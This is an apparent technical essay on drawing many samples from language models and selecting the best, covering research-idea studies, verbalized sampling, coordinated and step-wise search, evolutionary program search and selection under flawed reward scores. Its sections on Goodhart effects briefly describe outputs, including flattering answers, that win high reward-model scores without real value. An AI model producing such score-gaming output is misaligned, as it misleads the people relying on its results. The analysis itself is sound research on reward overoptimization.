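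A model then expanded the surviving ideas into full proposals and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. For comparison, 49 researchers wrote one proposal each. A third group consisted of AI proposals that one of the study's authors had picked by hand. Each group had 49 proposals, and 79 researchers rated proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

| | Human | AI, chosen by a model | AI, chosen by a researcher |
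|---|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Highest novelty | 7.00 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Average overall score | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |
| Highest overall score | 6.67 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

The best AI proposals scored higher than the best human one, despite the repetition. But the AI proposals were selected through a large search, whereas most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot and, on average, ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. Given this advantage, the model-chosen proposals' lead of 0.14 points in overall score is small, and it was not statistically significant.

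The highest scores may also be mostly luck. Each proposal had only two to four reviews. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas, spending about 100 hours on each. New reviewers then rated the resulting papers and code.

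| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended up with higher scores, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few projects.

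Part of the difference in effectiveness may be luck. In the first study, the 24 AI ideas had scored about half a point above the average AI idea, and the 19 human ideas about a quarter of a point below the average human one. If both gaps were due only to chance, they would explain about 0.75 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two drops, leaving more than a point unexplained.

The research ideas' scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. This makes reading many ideas an unreliable way to pick the best one. The same problem could affect the product ideas, since nobody built or sold the products.

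### Newer models

More recent models still concentrate on a few kinds of research idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified the earlier work that each of 11,683 published papers built on. They gave summaries of that work to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and asked each model for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted the human and AI ideas into categories.

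Of the human ideas, 12% started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. The human ideas come from papers that peer reviewers had accepted, so they do not show the range of ideas that researchers have before selection.

This narrowing may matter little in a large search. Even the model that made connections most often gave other kinds of idea 36% of the time, compared with 88% for the human papers, so it would need about 2.5 times as many draws to make up the difference. A search would need far more draws if one particular kind of excellent idea had become thousands of times rarer, but sorting ideas into seven broad categories could not reveal that.

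## Changing what the model samples

If training makes an output a thousand times rarer, finding it takes a thousand times as many samples, as long as the model and prompt stay the same. A different prompt, feedback from earlier samples or a better model can make the output more likely.

People often can't tell beforehand which of two generators is more likely to produce what they want. They can split the draws evenly between the two, and the search will then need at most about twice as many draws as it would with the better generator alone. That increase is small compared with the reduction in draws from a prompt that makes the wanted output 1,000 times as likely.

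### Asking for several candidates at once

Terwiesch and colleagues added personas to the prompt. To counter typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues instead propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several outputs in one call, with a probability for each. Their standard prompt requests five responses, sampled either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. Getting 100 outputs therefore takes 20 calls. In one variant the model reasons before it lists its responses, and in another the user keeps asking for five more in the same conversation.

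Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to a request. A request for a joke gets the most typical joke, but a request for five jokes with probabilities gets a typical list of jokes, which has some variety. They tested this by asking for US states. Direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the states appear in a public collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of only 0.12.

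In creative writing, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Lowering the probability threshold in the prompt increased diversity further. These results do not show how much verbalized sampling improves the best of 1,000 outputs.

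In verbalized sampling, quality falls when the model must list too many candidates in one call. It is also unclear how much asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers, using questions that have many valid ones. With up to 50 answers, the simple prompt covered 88.6% of the valid answers for Llama 8B and 89.8% for GPT-4o, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 79.2% and 68.6%.

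Much of that difference came from where the instruction appeared. The original prompt puts it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Models listed fewer answers when the instruction was there, even when it didn't ask for probabilities. With the instruction in the same place, asking for probabilities changed coverage by -5.5 to +7.2 percentage points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from asking for a list. However, these questions have short factual answers, and the results could differ for stories or research ideas.

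Models are also bad at following a distribution when they give one answer at a time. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Across their tests, the model could usually name the distribution and its parameters correctly, but the best method without training removed only 19% of the sampling error. Training that rewarded outcomes the model produced too rarely lowered the probability of heads to 4.1%, still about eight times the target.

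Verbalized sampling partly avoids this problem because the model writes a list of outputs with their probabilities, and an ordinary program can then draw from it. But the program can only draw outputs that are on the list. The method also doesn't check the probabilities, so a model told to give outputs with a probability below 0.10 can write "0.01" next to a stock joke.

### Draws that depend on each other

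Coordinating the draws can reduce duplicates, but its benefit is strictly limited if each draw, taken alone, keeps the same distribution.

Let each of K draws succeed with probability p. The best possible coordination would ensure that no two draws succeed together for as long as that is possible, which gives a coverage of Kp, or 1 if Kp is larger than 1. Independent draws have a coverage of 1 - (1 - p)^K. The difference between the two grows with p until p = 1/K and shrinks after that, so its maximum is:

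(1 - 1/K)^K

In *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, Helcig and Jaggi (2026) prove that this is the most that dependence between draws can add to coverage, even if the draws have different success rates. This maximum is about 0.35 for K = 10 and stays below 1/e (about 0.37) for every K. It can be reached only when every draw succeeds with probability 1/K. The table shows how quickly the advantage disappears for rarer outputs when K = 1,000.

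| Probability per draw | Coverage, independent draws | Coverage, best possible coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09995% | 0.1% |

If each draw has probability p of producing a particular output, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3/p independent draws or at least 0.95/p coordinated ones. Coordination can therefore cut the number of draws to about a third, which is useful but not enough for a search that needs 1,000 times as many draws as it can make.

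The same argument gives an upper limit on the expected quality of the best draw. The ideal arrangement divides the quality distribution into N equally probable slices and takes one draw from each, so the best draw is a random output from the top slice. For N = 1,000, this raises the expected best from 3.24 with independent draws to 3.37 for the standard normal distribution, and from 13.5 to 15.0 for the Pareto distribution with a = 3.

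*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to coordinate draws in practice without changing the distribution of any single one. Each possible text is assigned an interval on a line from 0 to 1. The interval is as long as the text's probability, and texts with the same opening lie next to each other. A random point on the line therefore picks each text with the right probability. QuasiMoTTo picks K evenly spaced points and shifts them all by the same random amount. Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere, but two points can no longer land close together.

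On four tasks, including Sudoku and mazes, QuasiMoTTo needed 25% to 47% fewer samples than independent sampling to reach the same coverage. Coverage was often close to the theoretical maximum, which left little room for better coordination to improve it with the same model. The models had at most 2 billion parameters and the answers were short. In long proofs, many different texts express the same idea, so points far apart on the line might still give the same method.

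Helcig and Jaggi's own sampler also changes the individual draws. It works with diffusion language models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in the tokens over many steps, in any order. The sampler generates ten answers in parallel. Before filling a blank in one answer, it lowers each token's score in proportion to how many of the other answers already have that token in the same position.

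On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the sampler raised coverage from 67.0% to 87.8% when the model could fill in the whole answer in any order, while the accuracy of single draws hardly changed. When the model worked in blocks of 32 tokens, which made its ordinary answers much better, coverage rose only from 89.7% to 93.5%. In a related test without blocks, the sampler reached 86.8% coverage, compared with 81.3% at the best temperature, so not all of the gain could have come from raising the temperature. All these results come from one family of diffusion models, with ten draws per problem.

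### Varying the plan before the solution

One way to get solutions that use different methods is to have the model choose a plan first. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, do this in two stages:

1. In one call, the model proposes several approaches to the problem. It either lists them with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, or builds a tree of decisions and picks different paths through it. They call the tree method GROOT.
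2. In separate calls, the model receives the problem with one of the approaches as a hidden instruction and writes a full solution.

On hard programming problems, both methods produced more correct programs than independent sampling did with the same number of solutions, but this comparison does not include the compute used by the planning call.

Raising the temperature can help more than using GROOT or listed approaches. In another task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct planned the next section of a story, and a plan scored well if it made the real next section easier to predict. With 16 plans for each of 6,295 sections, independent sampling produced at least one plan above the lowest quality threshold for 1,921 sections, compared with 2,775 for GROOT and 2,835 for listed approaches. At a temperature of 1.5, all three methods reached that threshold for nearly the same number of sections, between 5,310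 and 5,366.

In most of their experiments, Gurung and colleagues train the model on the varied solutions, which changes what the model itself samples. They trained on programming problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table gives average results on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks, using ordinary prompts for all models.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
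|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 64 independent draws per problem | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| The same, drawn at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Correct solutions from 4 GROOT plans per problem | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 listed plans per problem | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect solutions from 4 listed plans per problem | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

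Training on varied plans roughly tripled the original model's coverage at 64 attempts. Even training on incorrect solutions helped, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to try different approaches. The test is somewhat unfair to the original model because it used problems that model had mostly failed. A different model of equal ability would do better on them because it has different weaknesses. This bias does not explain why training on planned solutions worked so much better than training on independent ones, unless training on independent solutions left the model with almost the same weaknesses.

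Developers can also train for variety. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards, and Oh and colleagues adapted the sampling temperature during training. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that users can steer it toward different kinds of answer.

### Scoring partial work

The largest savings come from stopping bad attempts early. Suppose a rare output requires three steps in a row, each with a probability of 1/100. Independent sampling then takes a million complete draws on average to get all three right.

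If someone can score each step on its own, they can sample first steps until a good one appears, which takes 100 draws on average, then keep it and do the same for the second and third steps. The whole search takes about 300 draws on average, and 630 are enough 95% of the time. Each draw is also only one step long. For m steps that each have probability q, the average number of draws falls from (1/q)^m to m/q.

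Searching step by step depends on being able to score partial work, and often nobody can. A program may fail every test until its last line is right, and the first step of a new proof may look no more promising than many steps that lead nowhere. Suppose an output needs three good steps, 1% of the steps the model samples at each stage are good, and the scorer accepts every good step but also 10% of the bad ones. Only about 9% of the accepted steps are then good, so a search gets all three right about once in 1,300 tries. Each try takes about 27 draws, so the search needs about 36,000 draws on average. This is 120 times as many as with a perfect scorer, but still far fewer than the million needed when sampling whole outputs. A scorer that rejects the one unusual first step that works would be worse than none, because the search would never find the output.

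Li and colleagues avoid judging partial work directly. Their two-stage search uses the method described earlier for predicting the best of N from a few scores:

1. Generate K partial answers, each 100 tokens long.
2. Complete each one m times and score the completed answers.
3. Predict the best score that each partial answer would reach with the full budget.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on the partial answer with the highest prediction, and return the best answer found.

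They analyse a case in which the average score of a partial answer's completions varies normally between partial answers, and the scores of its completions vary normally around that average. Let t be the second standard deviation divided by the first. For a large enough budget N, they prove that the search does at least as well as best-of-N with N^(1+γ) draws, where:

γ = √2 · t / (4(t + 1)√(1 + t²))

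This is largest at t = 1, where γ = 1/8. A million draws are then worth at least 5.6 million ordinary ones. The advantage vanishes if either kind of variation is absent, because there is either nothing to choose between at the first stage or nothing to gain at the second.

Although the guarantee is modest, the potential gain is larger. With t = 1, perfectly picking the best of N partial answers and then drawing N completions of it would give roughly the result of N² ordinary draws. As in the three-step example, choosing well at each stage multiplies the effect of the draws instead of adding to it.

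In tests with two small models on competition mathematics, the search scored higher than best-of-N at every budget. With 300 draws per problem, using three partial answers and 40 trial completions of each, it reached a total score of 59.5 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 36.9 for best-of-N. Choosing the partial answer with the highest predicted best score also worked better than choosing the one with the highest average, by 91.2 to 61.5 at 500 draws. The totals are reward-model scores, not counts of correct answers. Some other AIME totals in the paper contradict each other, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

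Trial completions are less useful when success is all or nothing. In the three-step example, a good first step raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in 10,000. Forty completions would almost certainly all fail with or without that step, so they could not identify it as good. Li and colleagues' method needs scores that rise smoothly enough to tell from ordinary completions which opening is better.

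### Feeding earlier finds back

Evolutionary search applies the same idea without dividing the task into steps in advance. The model writes a complete output, a program scores it, and the best outputs so far go into the next prompt as examples to improve on. These examples change what the model is likely to write next. An output that would have been one in a billion for the first prompt may be one in a hundred for a prompt that contains something close to it.

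Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), an early success, searched for programs that build large "cap sets", sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. A program's score was the size of the set it built, so a slightly better program got a slightly higher score. FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs so that one good early program couldn't crowd out the rest, and it regularly replaced the weakest populations with copies of good programs from the others. After about a million samples, it found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496.

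FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), used stronger models and could edit much longer programs. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. A version that always started from the original program, rather than from earlier finds, did worse. This is good evidence that feeding earlier finds back to the model added something beyond a large number of samples.

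The more recent DIVE (2026), which Gurung and colleagues cite, evolves a population of skills written in ordinary language instead of a population of programs. It improves the skills using feedback from a verifier, while the model that uses them stays frozen.

All of these systems need a score that rewards partial progress. If there are no weaker solutions similar to the best one, or if they score worse than the current top outputs, the score can't guide the search toward the best solution, and the search is little better than ordinary sampling. Feeding the top outputs back to the model could even hurt, since it makes the model more likely to produce variations on them.

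### A better model

Every method so far relies on the model proposing the right steps with reasonable probability. A better model raises those probabilities directly, and small improvements at each step multiply across the solution. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof, doubling the chance of each step made the whole proof about a million times as likely.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of the first open problems that AI solved were Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The benchmark contains 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, selected for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300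 and 72 hours of working time.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Including attempts outside the official run, Astra reportedly solved five in total. It could not have memorised the solutions, because the training data of every model that Epoch AI (2026) evaluated ended before anyone had published one.

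The result suggests that a better model can find proofs that others miss at the same cost, but two problems are weak evidence. If all five systems were equally good and each problem were solved by one of them at random, Astra would solve both one time in 25, and the same system, whether Astra or another, would solve both one time in five.

The benchmark also can't show that the other models would fail in a larger search. A model that solves none of 68 problems with one attempt each could still have an average success rate of up to about 4%. One attempt per problem can't distinguish a success rate of 1% from one in a billion. At 1%, 300 attempts at a problem, costing up to $90,000, would have about a 95% chance of solving it, while at one in a billion no realistic budget would be enough.

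Each attempt also includes many draws from the model. In 72 hours, a model can try many ideas, check pieces of them in Lean and build on the ones that work. Astra's advantage might come from having better ideas, judging better which ones to pursue, or trying more ideas within the $300 budget. Giving a weaker model hundreds of attempts at the problems Astra solved would be a clearer test.

The closest thing to such a test is anecdotal. In August, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten other open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports an Anthropic mathematician's claim that Claude Fable, which was already public, reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a similar report that Fable and OpenAI's earlier model Sol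 both proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat sessions.

If these reports are right, existing models could already produce some of the proofs, and nobody had asked them to. However, the people who reran the problems knew which ones an AI could solve, which is an advantage when hundreds are open. The reports also leave out how many attempts the models needed, so they don't show whether the proofs came from a better generator or a longer search.

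## Selecting with an imperfect score

So far the selector has mostly used the true value of each output. Real selectors use a score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. As N grows, best-of-N finds outputs with higher scores, but a high score can come from a high value or a large positive error. How much each contributes depends on the tails of the distributions of V and X.

### The tail comparison

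Kwa and colleagues model hard selection as keeping a random output among those with U above a threshold t, and then raise t. Best-of-N with a large N is similar, because it returns an output near the score that one draw in N exceeds. They assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean, and prove two results:

- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and V has no upper limit, the average value of the kept outputs grows without bound.
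- If the error has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average value of the kept outputs returns to the average of all outputs.

In the second case, "heavy" has a slightly stronger meaning than before. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. "Sufficiently heavier" means that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p above 1. Swapping V and X gives a third result. If V has the sufficiently heavier tail, the average error of the kept outputs stays near its usual level, so their value grows without bound.

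The error's tail has to be heavier than the value's by a margin, as an example with power laws shows. Suppose value V and error X satisfy P(V > t) = t^(-c) and P(X > t) = t^(-a), with c larger than a. A score near t comes from high value with probability about t^(a-c), and in that case the output is worth about t. Such outputs therefore add about t^(1+a-c) to the average value, and this contribution vanishes as t grows only if c is greater than a + 1.

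Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when very high scores come with no gain in value. The search result is then no better or worse than a single random draw. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

They prove a related result for training with a KL penalty. Suppose the errors have the tail x^(-3), and training raises the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. The average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Raising the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, with a divergence of about 0.0003. A KL penalty therefore cannot rule out policies that raise the score through rare, huge errors, although training might not find them. Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N, so it would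 need at least ten million draws to make even the first change.

### Which tail of V to use

In these results, V is the value of an output sampled from the model, so its tail is the tail of the sampled quality distribution. Using the tail over all possible outputs instead can lead to the opposite conclusion.

Suppose the error has the tail x^(-3) for x ≥ 1, and values under the reference measure have the heavier tail v^(-1.5) for v ≥ 1. In 1,000 draws from the reference measure, the highest value has a median of about 128 and the largest error a median of about 11, so the most valuable output nearly always has the highest score. In a million draws, the median highest value is about 12,800, so the gain from selection is large and grows with the number of draws.

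Now suppose the generator gives high-value outputs so little weight that the values of its draws are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and the same mean as before, 3. The table gives the expected value of the selected output.

| N | Perfect selector | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Power-law error, x^(-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 4.54 | 4.09 | 4.13 |
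| 100 | 5.51 | 4.77 | 3.91 |
| 1,000 | 6.24 | 5.29 | 3.37 |
| 10,000 | 6.85 | 5.72 | 3.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.86 | 6.44 | 3.04 |

With the power-law error, the gain peaks at a small N and then almost disappears. The selector has the same errors with the reference measure, where it worked very well. The reweighting in the first section can therefore make a reliable search useless if it thins the tail of V but not the tail of X.

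*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how the selected value changes as N grows when real values have a ceiling. The selected value approaches the ceiling if the score's errors are normal, but returns to the average if they follow a power law. With Laplace errors, whose exponential tails fall between these cases, it levels off between the average and the ceiling. For example, suppose 10% of answers are correct, and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a Laplace error of scale 0.5. A very high score multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by e^2, so selection raises accuracy from 10% to at most about 45%, however large N is.

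### Errors also come from the generator

The sampling distribution also limits the harm from the selector's errors. A bad text that the selector scores too highly does no harm if the generator never produces it, so a narrow generator can make selection safer.

In an extreme example, Kwa and colleagues used an optimization method to search for strings of tokens that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best string scored only 1.9 points above the average for text from Llama 7B-chat. Its log-probability under Llama was about -1,340, a probability of about one in 10^582, so best-of-N would never find it.

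The outcome therefore depends on whether the generator thins the tail of value or the tail of error more. In the example above, suppose the generator's relative weight is the product of a factor that depends only on value and a factor that depends only on error, so that value and error stay independent.

| Exponents added by the generator | Value tail | Error tail | Result of very hard selection |
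|---|---|---|---|
| none | v^(-1.5) | x^(-3) | value grows without bound |
| 3 to value only | v^(-4.5) | x^(-3) | no gain |
| 3 to both | v^(-4.5) | x^(-6) | value grows without bound |

The favorable result still holds for the third generator, but the most valuable output in 1,000 draws has a median value of only about 5, compared with 128 for the first generator. A narrow generator can prevent bad selections but also produce few outputs worth selecting.

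Post-training can also make outputs that the selector overrates more common. If training uses the same flawed score, its target distribution multiplies each output's probability by e^((V+X)/b), so error X raises the probability as much as an equal amount of value V. If value and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s_V and s_X, the average value rises by s_V²/b and the average error by s_X²/b.

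### When error depends on value

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. A reward model may judge ordinary answers well but misjudge unusual ones, and an answer may get a high score because it replaces substance with flattery that people like.

Kwa and colleagues show that this good result can fail when the error depends on the value. In their example, the value V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. If the two are independent, harder selection raises V without limit. They then remove the error from every output whose value is outside the range from -1 to 1. This makes the selector more accurate, but the highest scores now come from mediocre outputs with large errors, because excellent outputs no longer have errors that raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting value as 0. It should be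 1, because a higher value still raises an output's score within that range, but in either case V no longer rises without limit.

Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. If errors are normal and their spread depends on an output's value, the value of the selected output converges, as N grows, on the value at which the spread is largest. If the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, best-of-N therefore ends up worse than a random draw, as it did in the simulation with the largest decline. Results got worse at large N even for one selector that ranked a random pair of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

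If V and X are jointly normal, dependence matters through their covariance c. The expected value of the best-scoring draw is then the average value plus:

e(N) · (s_V² + c) / √(s_V² + s_X² + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that selection keeps raising value whatever the covariance between value and error, as long as value varies more than error. When error varies more, a negative covariance can reverse the effect. With s_V² = 1 and s_X² = 4, the best-scoring of 1,000 draws has a value 1.45 above average if c = 0 and 1.15 below average if c = -1.5. In the second case, better outputs tend to get lower scores, so choosing the lowest score would be better.

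Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly on low-value outputs. In this case, selection drives value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. A light-tailed error is therefore reassuring only if we know something about how error and value are related.

### Right answers against wrong answers

For problems with a correct answer, Yano and colleagues avoid splitting the score into value and error. They compare the scores of right and wrong answers directly, which allows for dependence between error and correctness. Best-of-N succeeds if the best score among the right answers beats the best score among the wrong ones. As N grows, there are three regimes:

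- Right answers have the stronger upper tail, and accuracy approaches 100%.
- Wrong answers have the stronger upper tail, and accuracy approaches zero.
- The two tails are evenly matched, and accuracy settles somewhere in between.

If right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, then with enough samples the highest score will almost always come from the group with the larger standard deviation, as it did with the erratic generator earlier. When that group is the wrong answers, accuracy can rise at first and then collapse as more answers are sampled. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

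| N | Chance that the selected answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

This selector would score well on a test that pairs one right answer with one wrong answer, because it picks the right one 81% of the time.

An imperfect score is especially likely to select a wrong answer when right answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, the scores of right and wrong answers each have a standard deviation of 1, and right answers score 1 point higher on average. A sample of 1,000 contains a right answer 63% of the time, but its highest-scoring answer is right less than 2% of the time, because at least one of the roughly 999 wrong answers usually scores higher than any right one. Accuracy approaches 100% as the number of draws grows, but reaching 50% would take roughly ten trillion draws.

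In Yano and colleagues' data from real reward models, right answers usually had higher average scores, while wrong answers often had the larger variance. This combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as more outputs are drawn, although the fall can begin after far more draws than anyone takes. They propose fitting two normal curves to the scores as they come in, treating the lower curve as the wrong answers, and stopping just before the highest score is likely to come from that curve. With the reward model that failed most often, this improved accuracy on the affected problems and used fewer samples. The method works only if the upper curve represents the right answers, but on about 11% of problems, wrong answers had the higher average score.

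### Measured tails

Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked light-tailed, as the first section described, and so did a small Pythia-based reward model's scores for random tokens. Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too, since a light-tailed sum of two heavy-tailed quantities would be unusual. Yet Gao and colleagues (2023) found that optimizing hard against small reward models lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and value were not independent.

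Later work gives reasons to distrust estimates of tail shape. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored four models' completions of 30,000 prompts with a toxicity classifier. The estimated tail index, which is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones, was between 0.9 and 1.2 for the top 5% of scores. But the classifier's scores are probabilities, so they pile up near 1, and the fitted tail described them badly. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, the index for the top 1% was between -0.18 and 0, indicating light or bounded tails. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, two conditions seemed to differ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Reward-model scores could have the same problems.

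Converting probabilities to log-odds keeps the outputs in the same order, so best-of-N makes the same choices. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also preserves order when it uses a power transformation to make a reward heavy-tailed. The shape of the score's tail therefore cannot show by itself whether best-of-N will work. The theorems compare value and error in the same units, but a reward model's scores have no fixed relation to the units of value.

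Gui and colleagues use a more useful measure, the average true value of outputs at each percentile of the score. Increasing N can make best-of-N worse only if this curve falls somewhere, and at large N only the top of the curve matters. They tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with known answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were right more often than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, where choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers instead of a random one lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points with Starling-7B and 8 with Nemotron-340B.

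This is better evidence than the shape of a tail, and it is fairly reassuring outside programming. But it stops at 32 draws, and a fault in the top thousandth of scores would rarely show up in so few. The failures also depended on which generator was paired with which reward model, so a selector that works with one generator still needs testing with another.

### Adjusting selection to the scores

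Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, make selection more or less aggressive for each prompt. Their "heavy tail" means something different from the one above. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the tail is heavy if many responses score close to the maximum. The method works as follows:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Use the top √N scores to estimate k, which is larger when more responses crowd near the maximum.
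3. Set A = 1 + k/(k + k0), where k0 is a typical value of k.
4. Pick a response at random, with weight (1 + (A - 1) · score/L)^(1/(A - 1)), where L controls how strongly scores count.

When A is near 1, the weight is nearly exponential in the score, so selection is close to best-of-N if L is small. When A is near 2, the weight rises linearly with the score. With L = 0.1 and the exponential weight, a response that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5. With the linear weight, it is only 1.7 times as likely.

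Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 draws on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and chat requests. With best-of-N, true quality often rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. Linear weighting avoided the fall but soon stopped improving. Best-of-Tails reached higher quality than linear weighting and also avoided the fall.

This caution makes a rare, excellent output less likely to be selected. Suppose one of 1,000 responses is a breakthrough that scores 1, and the other 999 score 0.5. Best-of-N always returns the breakthrough. With L = 0.1, the exponential weight returns it 13% of the time and the linear weight 0.2% of the time. Best-of-Tails also uses only scores, so it cannot distinguish a breakthrough from an equally rare mistake with the same score. Hsu and colleagues note that the estimate of k is noisy with fewer than 50 draws and that a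 score distribution with several peaks can distort it.

Labeled examples allow a more direct remedy. Gui and colleagues used half of each task's prompts to choose a maximum N wherever the top-scoring answers were worse than average, then tested it on the other half. On the six failing combinations, this raised accuracy by about 9 points over always using 32 draws. The method requires knowing the true value of some top-scoring outputs, which is hard when searching for something nobody has seen before.
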